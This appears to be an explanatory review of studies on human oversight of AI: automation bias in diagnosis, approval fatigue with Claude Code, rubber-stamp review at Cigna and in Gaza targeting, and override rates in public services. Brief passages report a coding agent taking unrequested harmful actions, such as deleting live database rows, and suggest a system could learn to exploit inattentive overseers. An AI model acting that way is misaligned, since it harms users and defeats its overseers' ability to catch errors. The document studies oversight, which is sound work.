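*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a good system breaks down. After reading that an AI system was 96% accurate, 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of its recommendations. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which gave participants an extra clue that something was wrong.

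Participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly and 58% of the last ten. The system was wrong on all of the last ten, so participants rejected its wrong answers more often than they accepted them. But half of the participants also classified each recording before seeing the recommendation, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly. The advice, rather than harder recordings, therefore probably caused the decline.

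Participants also did worse than the system while it was working. It was correct on about 90% of the first ten recordings, and they scored nine percentage points lower because they overrode it when it was right. A hospital that added these people as a safeguard would have had lower accuracy while the system worked and only partial protection when it failed.

Few participants realised that the system had failed. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. In the block where every recommendation was wrong, average trust in the system was still 3.03 on a five-point scale, just above the midpoint.

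An operator can reject a wrong answer without noticing that the system is broken. A benefits officer might correct several refusals that involve lump sums and take each for an isolated mistake. The families affected would get their money, but the officer would have no reason to warn colleagues, who would go on approving refusals with the same mistake.

The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 early-career doctors and 11 experienced doctors. Neither professional experience nor self-rated skill with heart sounds made a difference to the results, but with so few experienced doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

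### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One popular remedy is to have operators decide on an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique. It is meant to get people to examine the evidence first, so that they treat the machine's advice as one more piece of evidence. Schlicker and colleagues expected the technique to help. They randomly assigned 24 participants to decide before seeing the recommendation and 24 to see the recommendation first.

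Deciding first made no difference overall. In the last block, where the system was always wrong, participants who had decided first were correct 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Many of them must have reached the right answer and then given it up. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell during the experiment, although those answers remained about as good as before. It also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

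*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two orders in a trial with 70 American doctors. The doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its diagnosis with theirs. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Both scores were higher than the 75% that doctors scored before consulting the AI. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial mainly shows how people use good advice. But among the doctors who decided first, the AI's advice lowered the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised it in 52.

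The trial also revealed a problem with having doctors decide first. These doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers. An operator who wants a second opinion should therefore get the system's answer before showing it their own.

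A log of approvals, like the entropy measure, does not distinguish careful agreement from blind approval. If officers record a decision before the recommendation appears, the office can see what they first thought, how often they changed their minds, and whether the changes were improvements. This is another reason to ask operators to decide first, even if it does not make them more accurate. However, an officer with 2.4 minutes for each file would have to make two decisions in that time.

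### How far expertise protects

Experience made a large difference in an older experiment on breast X-rays. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed the suggested grades came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

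| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups of radiologists graded mammograms almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, even the very experienced graded fewer than half of the 12 mammograms correctly on average (between five and six), and the inexperienced graded between two and three correctly.

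The table does not show how much of the misgrading the suggestions caused. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with those of radiologists working without AI, so the radiologists might have misgraded some of the 12 mammograms anyway. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient's treatment depended on the grades.

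Expertise also helped, though less, in an experiment with chest X-rays. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight cases to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each doctor received wrong advice on two cases. Among the radiologists, 28% got both of these cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Two cases are too few to show that any individual doctor is gullible, but the groups clearly differed.

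For a third experiment, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) invented a disease and a drug for it, so physicians' medical knowledge could not help them. They recruited 120 physicians and excluded 15 who failed attention checks. The other 105, who had an average of 13 years' experience, each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

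The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and to 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the physicians' average ratings were 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, but physicians still trusted the labels and did not realise that it was useless.

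The physicians' own treatment choices help explain why they did not learn from the evidence. At the treatment rates they chose, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. A physician who only counted recoveries would think the AI was right. To check, the physician had to compare treated with untreated patients, but on average left only three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated. A benefits office could be misled in the same way. If it investigates only the claimants its software flags as likely frauds, all the fraud it finds will be among them, even if the software flags people at random.

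These results disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of expertise. The radiologists had practised the task they were tested on, and the image contained evidence against the wrong advice. The physicians in the drug experiment had to track recovery rates under two labels, and years of treating patients may give little practice at that. Vinas and Matute, with Blanco, had earlier found the same pattern in ordinary internet users. The heart-sound study falls in between. The recordings contained the evidence, but the participants came from many specialties, and experience in anaesthesia, for example, doesn't necessarily make someone good at recognising a murmur. Chance may also account for some of the disagreement, because few experienced people took part in the heart-sound and mammogram studies.

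In line with this explanation, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with AI errors more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. An officer who knows the benefit rules can check the refusal of the family with the one-off payment against the bank letter in the file, but that knowledge would not reveal that a software update last month had doubled the number of wrong refusals. The office is more likely to see the increase in its appeal figures, so Schlicker and colleagues want deployers and developers to share monitoring.

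### Bad advice from any source

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged. The others received recommendations with serious errors in three cases.

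Doctors given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about twice as large.

The course may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

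A more basic objection is that the trial shows the effect of bad information in general. A wrong laboratory report or a mistaken colleague might have misled the doctors just as much. The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. Only a third group that received no advice could have separated the two effects.

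The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports the objection. They told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, although human experts had written all of it. Wrong advice reduced the doctors' accuracy about as much under either label. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality but followed it just as much. An operator's stated scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that they will resist its mistakes.

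Other studies address the missing third group by comparing accuracy with and without advice. The review of medical education describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below baseline, and the heart-sound study found the same when it compared aided with unaided answers. So bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice, whether or not it matters that the advice comes from a machine. But a machine can mislead far more people than a mistaken colleague, who misleads only the few who ask. A faulty benefits system can give every officer in the country the same bad advice on the same morning.

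The Pakistani team then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for them, three of which again contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was a traffic light with a numerical rating of the particular recommendation, which the researchers calculated by averaging the ratings of three AI models from different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

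The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because a red light shows a busy doctor which answer to doubt, and a general accuracy figure doesn't. The participants in the heart-sound study also had a general accuracy figure, and Schlicker and colleagues suspect that it made them trust the system too much.

The light depends on the other models recognising the error. The researchers had planted these errors, so ChatGPT's competitors had no particular reason to share them. If a model makes an error on its own, the others may make it too, and they might then give it a green light. Doctors who had learned to rely on the light would probably be less suspicious of that recommendation than if they had seen no light.

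Less evidence supports other remedies. Explanations of the AI's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to the medical education review. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help. This claim matters to the case for holding operators liable, but the mammogram experiment did not test it.

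### When the machine says nothing

Most of these experiments concern advice shown on the screen. An operator may find it harder to question an AI's failure to flag something, because there is no claim to examine. Sánchez describes a study that tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

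The eye-tracking data suggest why the readers missed cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, says that the readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. At least some of them had barely looked at the cancer, rather than studying it and then dismissing it because the AI disagreed.

The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors. But it exposes a weakness in the common practice of saving time by having people review only what the software flags. If officers in the benefits office read only the refusals and let the grants through, they will catch hardly any of the system's wrong grants, however skilled they are, though this may still be a sensible use of limited hours.

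### Approval fatigue

The largest experiment involved programming instead of medicine. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user to approve them. A command may just list the files in a folder, or it may delete a database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it was measuring. The researchers replaced the text of one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the testers did not know that.

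Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. An automated check, which uses an AI classifier to block risky actions, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic reports that these included 800 that a human had approved, and that humans blocked six that the check allowed.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
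| Human approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check alone would let 116 dangerous commands through. Adding a human reviewer reduces this to 110, an improvement of about half a percentage point. Adding the check to a human reviewer working alone cuts the number from 910 to 110.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the machine's, they would have caught about 16, or 13.6%. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people as well, and those are the ones for which a second reviewer is most useful.

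An office could still decide that finding six in a thousand was worthwhile if each one would have destroyed its records, but it would have to weigh that against the work of reading all the harmless requests. It might do better if the check passed only doubtful commands to a person, who would then see few requests and have a reason to take each one seriously. The trial did not test that arrangement.

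Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the check or the testers blocked in the trial, and a check that blocked every command would score 100%. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no projects of their own to lose. Even so, only a very large correction would bring 13.6% close to 89%.

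The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. This is the clearest experimental evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with approving many requests in a row.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people instead of tracking the same person over time. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it did not, the testers who got through 50 requests may have included more people who click quickly and might have missed the command wherever it appeared. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% could then be due to which testers remained, not to fatigue.

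Fatigue also cannot be the main reason for the poor result, because even early in a session people missed about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have come to expect harmless requests from everyday work, where Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. Rest breaks might raise the share of dangerous commands people catch from 5% back to 17%, but that would still be a bad safeguard. An office with the same problem would need to change what its officers see, for example by sending them fewer files and including a specific reason to doubt each one.

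### Time pressure

The rushed benefits officer has a daily target as well as a long series of files. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied time pressure separately from repetition. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first alone, then at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Both times, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working system that made its own mistakes, and it was highly accurate on about half of the images.

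In part of the analysis, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level a sample needs for a certain DNA test. They then looked for cases in which an expert had been right when working alone but followed the AI to a wrong answer.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
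| Correct answers that experts gave up for the AI's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The experts gave up correct answers about 7% of the time, with or without the countdown. With the countdown, however, their estimates in those cases were further from the truth, and they generally moved closer to the AI's figures. The difference in error size is suggestive at best, because it comes from only 19 cases in each condition. The increase in reliance is better supported because it uses nearly all the estimates.

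The 7% is a share of all the estimates that experts made with the AI, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. When the AI is wrong, experts who started out right must therefore follow it more than 7% of the time. The AI made experts' estimates more accurate on average, but it also led to more mistakes at the 25% line, where a mistake changes a patient's treatment. Experts followed the AI from the right side of that line to the wrong side 38 times, and from the wrong side to the right side 29 times.

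Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less. In the statistical model, reliance was about 0.18 lower on the scale from 0 to 1 for those with over 15 years than for those with under five. Rosbach and colleagues warn that relying less on the AI can also mean ignoring good advice, so lower reliance is not in itself a sign of better judgment.

Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that it does, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that people relied on automation less. In a study of predictions about students' performance, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people with little time adjusted less from the AI's suggestion. The results may differ because using advice also takes time. Copying the answer is quickest when it is a single number beside the image,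 but if the operator has to open another window and interpret a chart, it may be quicker to ignore the machine and guess.

On that explanation, the rushed benefits officer is in the worse position, because accepting the recommendation takes one click on "approve". An office could make agreeing no quicker than disagreeing, for example by requiring a short reason for both. Requiring written reasons only for disagreement, one of the pressures Wagner lists, makes agreeing the quicker option.

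A countdown also differs from a daily target because the pathologists could not save five seconds on an easy image and spend them on a hard one, as an officer with 200 files can. The experiment therefore does not test how well people choose which files deserve the time, a skill that matters a great deal in the office. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases, not from a clock on each one.

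### From the laboratory to the office

Errors were far more common in most of these experiments than in any system people would knowingly keep using. The advice was wrong for half of the heart sounds, half of the cases seen by doctors who received planted errors in the Pakistani trials, 30% of the later mammograms and a quarter of the chest X-rays. People who see so many errors have more chances to become suspicious. In the benefits office, where perhaps one refusal in fifty is wrong, an officer who reviews 60 refusals a day would see about one wrong refusal a day. Anthropic's trial, with one dangerous command in a whole session, comes closest to this error rate, and its participants caught the smallest share of errors. But they also differed from the doctors in their training and task, so the rarity of the danger may not explain the result.

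Other features of the laboratory make people look worse at catching errors than they are. Most participants had only the information on the screen, whereas a doctor who doubts a heart sound in a clinic can examine the patient, order a scan or ask a colleague, and a benefits officer can telephone the family. Participants also knew that no patient would suffer and no claimant would fall behind on rent. Real stakes might make them more careful, though real workplaces also have interruptions, tiredness and other work waiting. These experiments can't show which influence is stronger, so their percentages are not forecasts for any particular office.

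People and AI can also do well together even if the people catch few of the AI's errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, which can be a sign of missed cases, were no more common. The trial involved real patients and working radiologists, but it measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, not how often a radiologist caught an AI mistake.

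Experiments that last an hour also cannot show how years of working with AI affect the operator. The evidence is thin, but one study of Polish endoscopy centres, which Sánchez also reviews, gives reason for concern. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before their centres adopted it, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so the patients or the season may explain some of the fall. If AI was the cause, an operator who could catch errors when hired may gradually lose that ability, and an employer who tested people only at the start would not find out.

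## Records of approval rates and review times in systems in use

Organisations that use AI often record how many recommendations each reviewer approved or overrode, and sometimes how many seconds the reviewer took. These records cover real decisions, sometimes hundreds of thousands. But they rarely show whether each decision was right, because organisations generally use reviewers when they don't already know the right answers.

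### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose officers in the benefits office approve 98% of the refusals the system recommends, and one in fifty of those recommendations is wrong. An officer who overturned every wrong refusal and no others would approve exactly 98%. An officer who overturned one refusal in fifty at random would have the same approval rate but miss nearly all the errors.

An approval rate does sometimes limit how good the reviewers can have been. If they approve a share A of the recommendations and a share e is wrong, the share of errors they catch cannot be more than

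(1 − A) / e

If officers approved 98% of the system's refusals and 2% of the refusals were wrong, the officers may have caught anywhere from none to all of the errors. If 20% were wrong, they could have caught at most one error in ten. The office therefore needs to know the error rate, which it can estimate by having experts decide a random sample of the files again, without a deadline.

Other facts also help to distinguish an accurate system from an inattentive reviewer, though each can mislead.

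| Fact | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in a re-checked sample | Whether the overrides fall on the cases that are wrong | The experts may make the same mistakes as the reviewers |
| Seconds per case | Whether there was time to read the evidence | An average hides how the reviewer divided the time |
| Response to planted errors | Whether the reviewer notices a known mistake | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
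| Cost of overriding | Whether approval means agreement | The cost may be informal, such as a manager's displeasure |

Changes over time are also informative. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi suggest watching for reviewers who get faster while their approval rate stays the same, who spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of its purpose. For example, if an office required officers to spend five minutes on each refusal, they might leave the file open for that long without reviewing it.

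### Commands and plans in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users reject plans 13 times as often as individual requests, so it is unlikely that they approve the agent's proposals indiscriminately.

The form of the request may explain much of the difference. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent would do, and users can compare it with what they wanted. To judge a command, they may need to know things that the request doesn't mention, such as whether colleagues use the same database. Plans are also less frequent than permission requests, which can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan if the agent has not started on it.

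But users can reject a plan just because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% does not show that they are good at spotting danger. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful than average. Even a sound plan can lead to a harmful action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and so had less reason to check the steps.

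Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve permission requests by reflex, though it concedes that most requests probably concern safe commands. The rate alone cannot support that conclusion, because if fewer than 3% of commands were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refused only those would approve more than 97%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false alarms measured on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, a method that makes sense only if nearly all of those actions were harmless. The trial with planted commands is better evidence of inattention, because most testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

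The same engineering article gave an earlier approval rate of 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that users had become less attentive, that the agent had improved, or that Anthropic had counted differently.

Many actions also run without a user being asked to approve them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. Since nobody approves or rejects anything in those sessions, the share of all actions that go ahead without objection must be higher than 97%.

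Anthropic's one record of harm in real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% in sessions where the automated check replaced manual approval. Users had chosen their own settings, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference may have other causes. Some of the harmful commands may also have run under a user's standing rule instead of a fresh approval.

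### Denials signed in batches

Review times can reveal more than approval rates, especially when they are too short for the reviewer to have read the claim. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published review times from internal documents of Cigna, an American health insurer. Cigna's PxDx software compares the procedure on a doctor's bill with the patient's diagnosis. When the two do not match Cigna's list, a doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director signs the denial. The documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

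Cigna's doctors denied about 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which adds up to about 100 hours of reviewing. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 denials in ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

These reviewers had medical training and the formal authority to decide, but according to the former employees they lacked the time and information to use them. The costs help explain why. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, so a careful review of each claim would have cost more than it saved. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly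 scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

Cigna rejects this account in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, which describes PxDx as simple code-matching for about 50 low-cost procedures, without algorithms or AI. It says that Cigna's medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that most patients pay nothing extra. The trade publication Becker's reports in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that, according to Cigna, a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. The former doctor also mentioned batches of 50, so the two accounts differ mainly over what the physician does with each claim.

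If Cigna is right about the technology, PxDx is not AI in the usual sense. It is still relevant because a person who signs a machine's output in 1.2 seconds has little time to check it, whether the machine uses a neural network or a list.

Cigna also says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that PxDx checks. Doctors deal only with the mismatches, so this figure doesn't measure their decisions. More useful figures would be how often doctors overturned a proposed denial and how many denials were correct, but neither Cigna nor its critics have published them. Appeals are a poor substitute because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. One patient who appealed, a physician, waited seven months for an outside reviewer to confirm that his $350 blood test had been necessary.

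Patients have sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of their case to continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and the court held that a director who merely "pushes the button" does not fulfil that promise. It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. However, courts assume that the claimants' allegations are true when deciding a motion to dismiss, and the evidence had already shown that three of the six patients' claims never went through PxDx.

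In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that they were still questioning witnesses in August 2026 and proposes a schedule with arguments about a class action lasting until March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the figure is right.

### A reviewer who refused to hurry

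Cigna's records also include a case closer to that of the rushed benefits officer. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed recommendations from nurses, not from PxDx. On its monthly dashboard, Cigna allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval of treatment. Day read the medical records and cleared fewer cases than most of her colleagues.

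Reading the records exposed errors. In one file, a nurse had entered a mother's name instead of the name of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. In another, a nurse had recommended denying an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient had injured a hip. By October 2020, Day's managers had put her on a plan that required a productivity score of at least 70%, slightly below the median for medical directors, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed.

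Cigna calls Day a disgruntled former employee and denies using the dashboard to evaluate its medical directors, though it has acknowledged that managers might consult the dashboard about someone far slower than their peers. To test what the score measured, Rucker and Armstrong added up the minutes allotted to each doctor's cases and divided the total by the hours worked. This reproduced 87% of the scores on the dashboard and came within two percentage points of nearly all the rest.

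The score therefore appears to have measured speed, and an organisation that records only speed will rank its most careful reviewer among its worst. Day says she repeatedly asked how often decisions were overturned on appeal, but nobody would tell her.

### A check that could not find the error

An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target in Gaza, which is probably the best-known review time in the debate on AI. The journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. According to Fortune (2024), the system reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and the resulting list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people at one point.

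According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to examine the underlying intelligence or thoroughly check the machine's reasons. One source described the staff as a "rubber stamp" and reported personally spending about 20 seconds on a target, only to check that the target was male.

The officers reportedly knew that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking a target's sex could remove a woman from the list, but it could not identify a man whom Lavender had mistaken for a militant. Spending ten minutes on the same check would not have caught more of those errors, so what a reviewer checks can matter more than how long the review takes.

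The sources said the checks were brief because the list was long and most people on it were of low importance. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". If these accounts are accurate, the officers reviewing the targets did not choose how fast they worked, though they may still have been responsible for authorising attacks on people whose files they had not read.

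The IDF, Israel's army, disputes the account. In its statement to the Guardian, it said that it attacks only military targets, described the system as simply a database for cross-checking intelligence, and denied using AI to identify militants. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Neither this requirement nor the 20-second figure establishes what analysts did, and the figure is one person's description of their own habit, not a measurement. The Washington Times (2024) notes that Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems.

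### How often public officials override

Three European public services are often cited as examples of officials seldom overriding a system's assessment. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a domestic violence victim will be attacked again. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's risk level in 95% of cases. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to assess prisoners, partly to inform decisions on leave and release. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff departed from its result in 3.2% of cases. In Poland, the digital rights group Panoptykon found that job-centre advisers changed the category the system assigned to an unemployed person in fewer than 1% of cases.

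The similar override rates are hard to compare because the officials had different powers. Police officers using VioGén could raise a victim's risk level but not lower it, so the 5% measures only how often they thought the system had rated the risk too low. The Polish advisers could change a category in either direction, but their low rate may reflect the pressure from managers described earlier more than their own opinion of the system.

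In all three services, staff also supplied much of the information the system used to calculate its result. An adviser who disagreed with a category could change an answer in the questionnaire, and the log would then show agreement. So an override rate can be low because staff influenced the result through their answers, as well as because they were inattentive. The figures are several years old, and Spain introduced a new version of VioGén in 2025.

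Some officials override a system often, and with good reason. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. A system scores each case using county records, but not what the caller has just told the worker. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time, according to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

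For a time, a fault in the software made some scores wrong, which made it possible to test whether the workers' disagreement with its scores was useful. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what those scores should have been and compared the workers' decisions. The workers, who had not been told about the fault, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

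That is much better evidence than an override rate, because it shows that the workers were more likely to override miscalculated scores. It does not prove that every override was right, since even a correctly calculated score can point to the wrong decision. But the workers had their own information about the case, which Cigna's doctors reportedly lacked. The benefits officer would also have such information after telephoning the family that had the one-off payment.

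### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

A log from a system's first month may also overstate how well its reviewers perform later, if their skills decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that reviewers' skills do decline, and summarise their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out the irony that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for when it fails.

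They argue that people keep their judgment sharp by looking for evidence, considering alternatives and working through difficult cases. People get less of this practice when an AI agent does the work, and they lose track of what the agent is doing because they rarely have to intervene. The agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can examine them, so its overseer takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They conclude that when a rare and serious failure comes, the overseer has less skill and less knowledge of the situation than someone who had been doing the work throughout.

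Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, the system may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, giving overseers even less reason to look closely.

The endoscopy study described earlier is the closest thing to field evidence, since doctors found fewer growths without AI after their centres had adopted it. But those doctors still performed every examination themselves, with AI as an aid, so their experience may not carry over to people who only approve a machine's work. Much of the other evidence has the same limitation. The paper cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with help is different from checking one for errors. It also cites software developers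 who find reviewing an agent's work dull and feel distant from the code. These developers do oversee AI, but their boredom doesn't show that they have lost skill.

Tiredness and loss of skill also need different remedies. A break may relieve approval fatigue, but it will not help an officer remember benefit rules forgotten after two years of clicking "approve".

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but must authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Their reply shows that the two tasks differ, but not that people cannot learn the harder one. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. The reply is that these help only a person who still has the skill and attention to use them. That seems right for the untrained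 benefits officer, who could read a full account of how the system had treated the lump sum and find nothing wrong.

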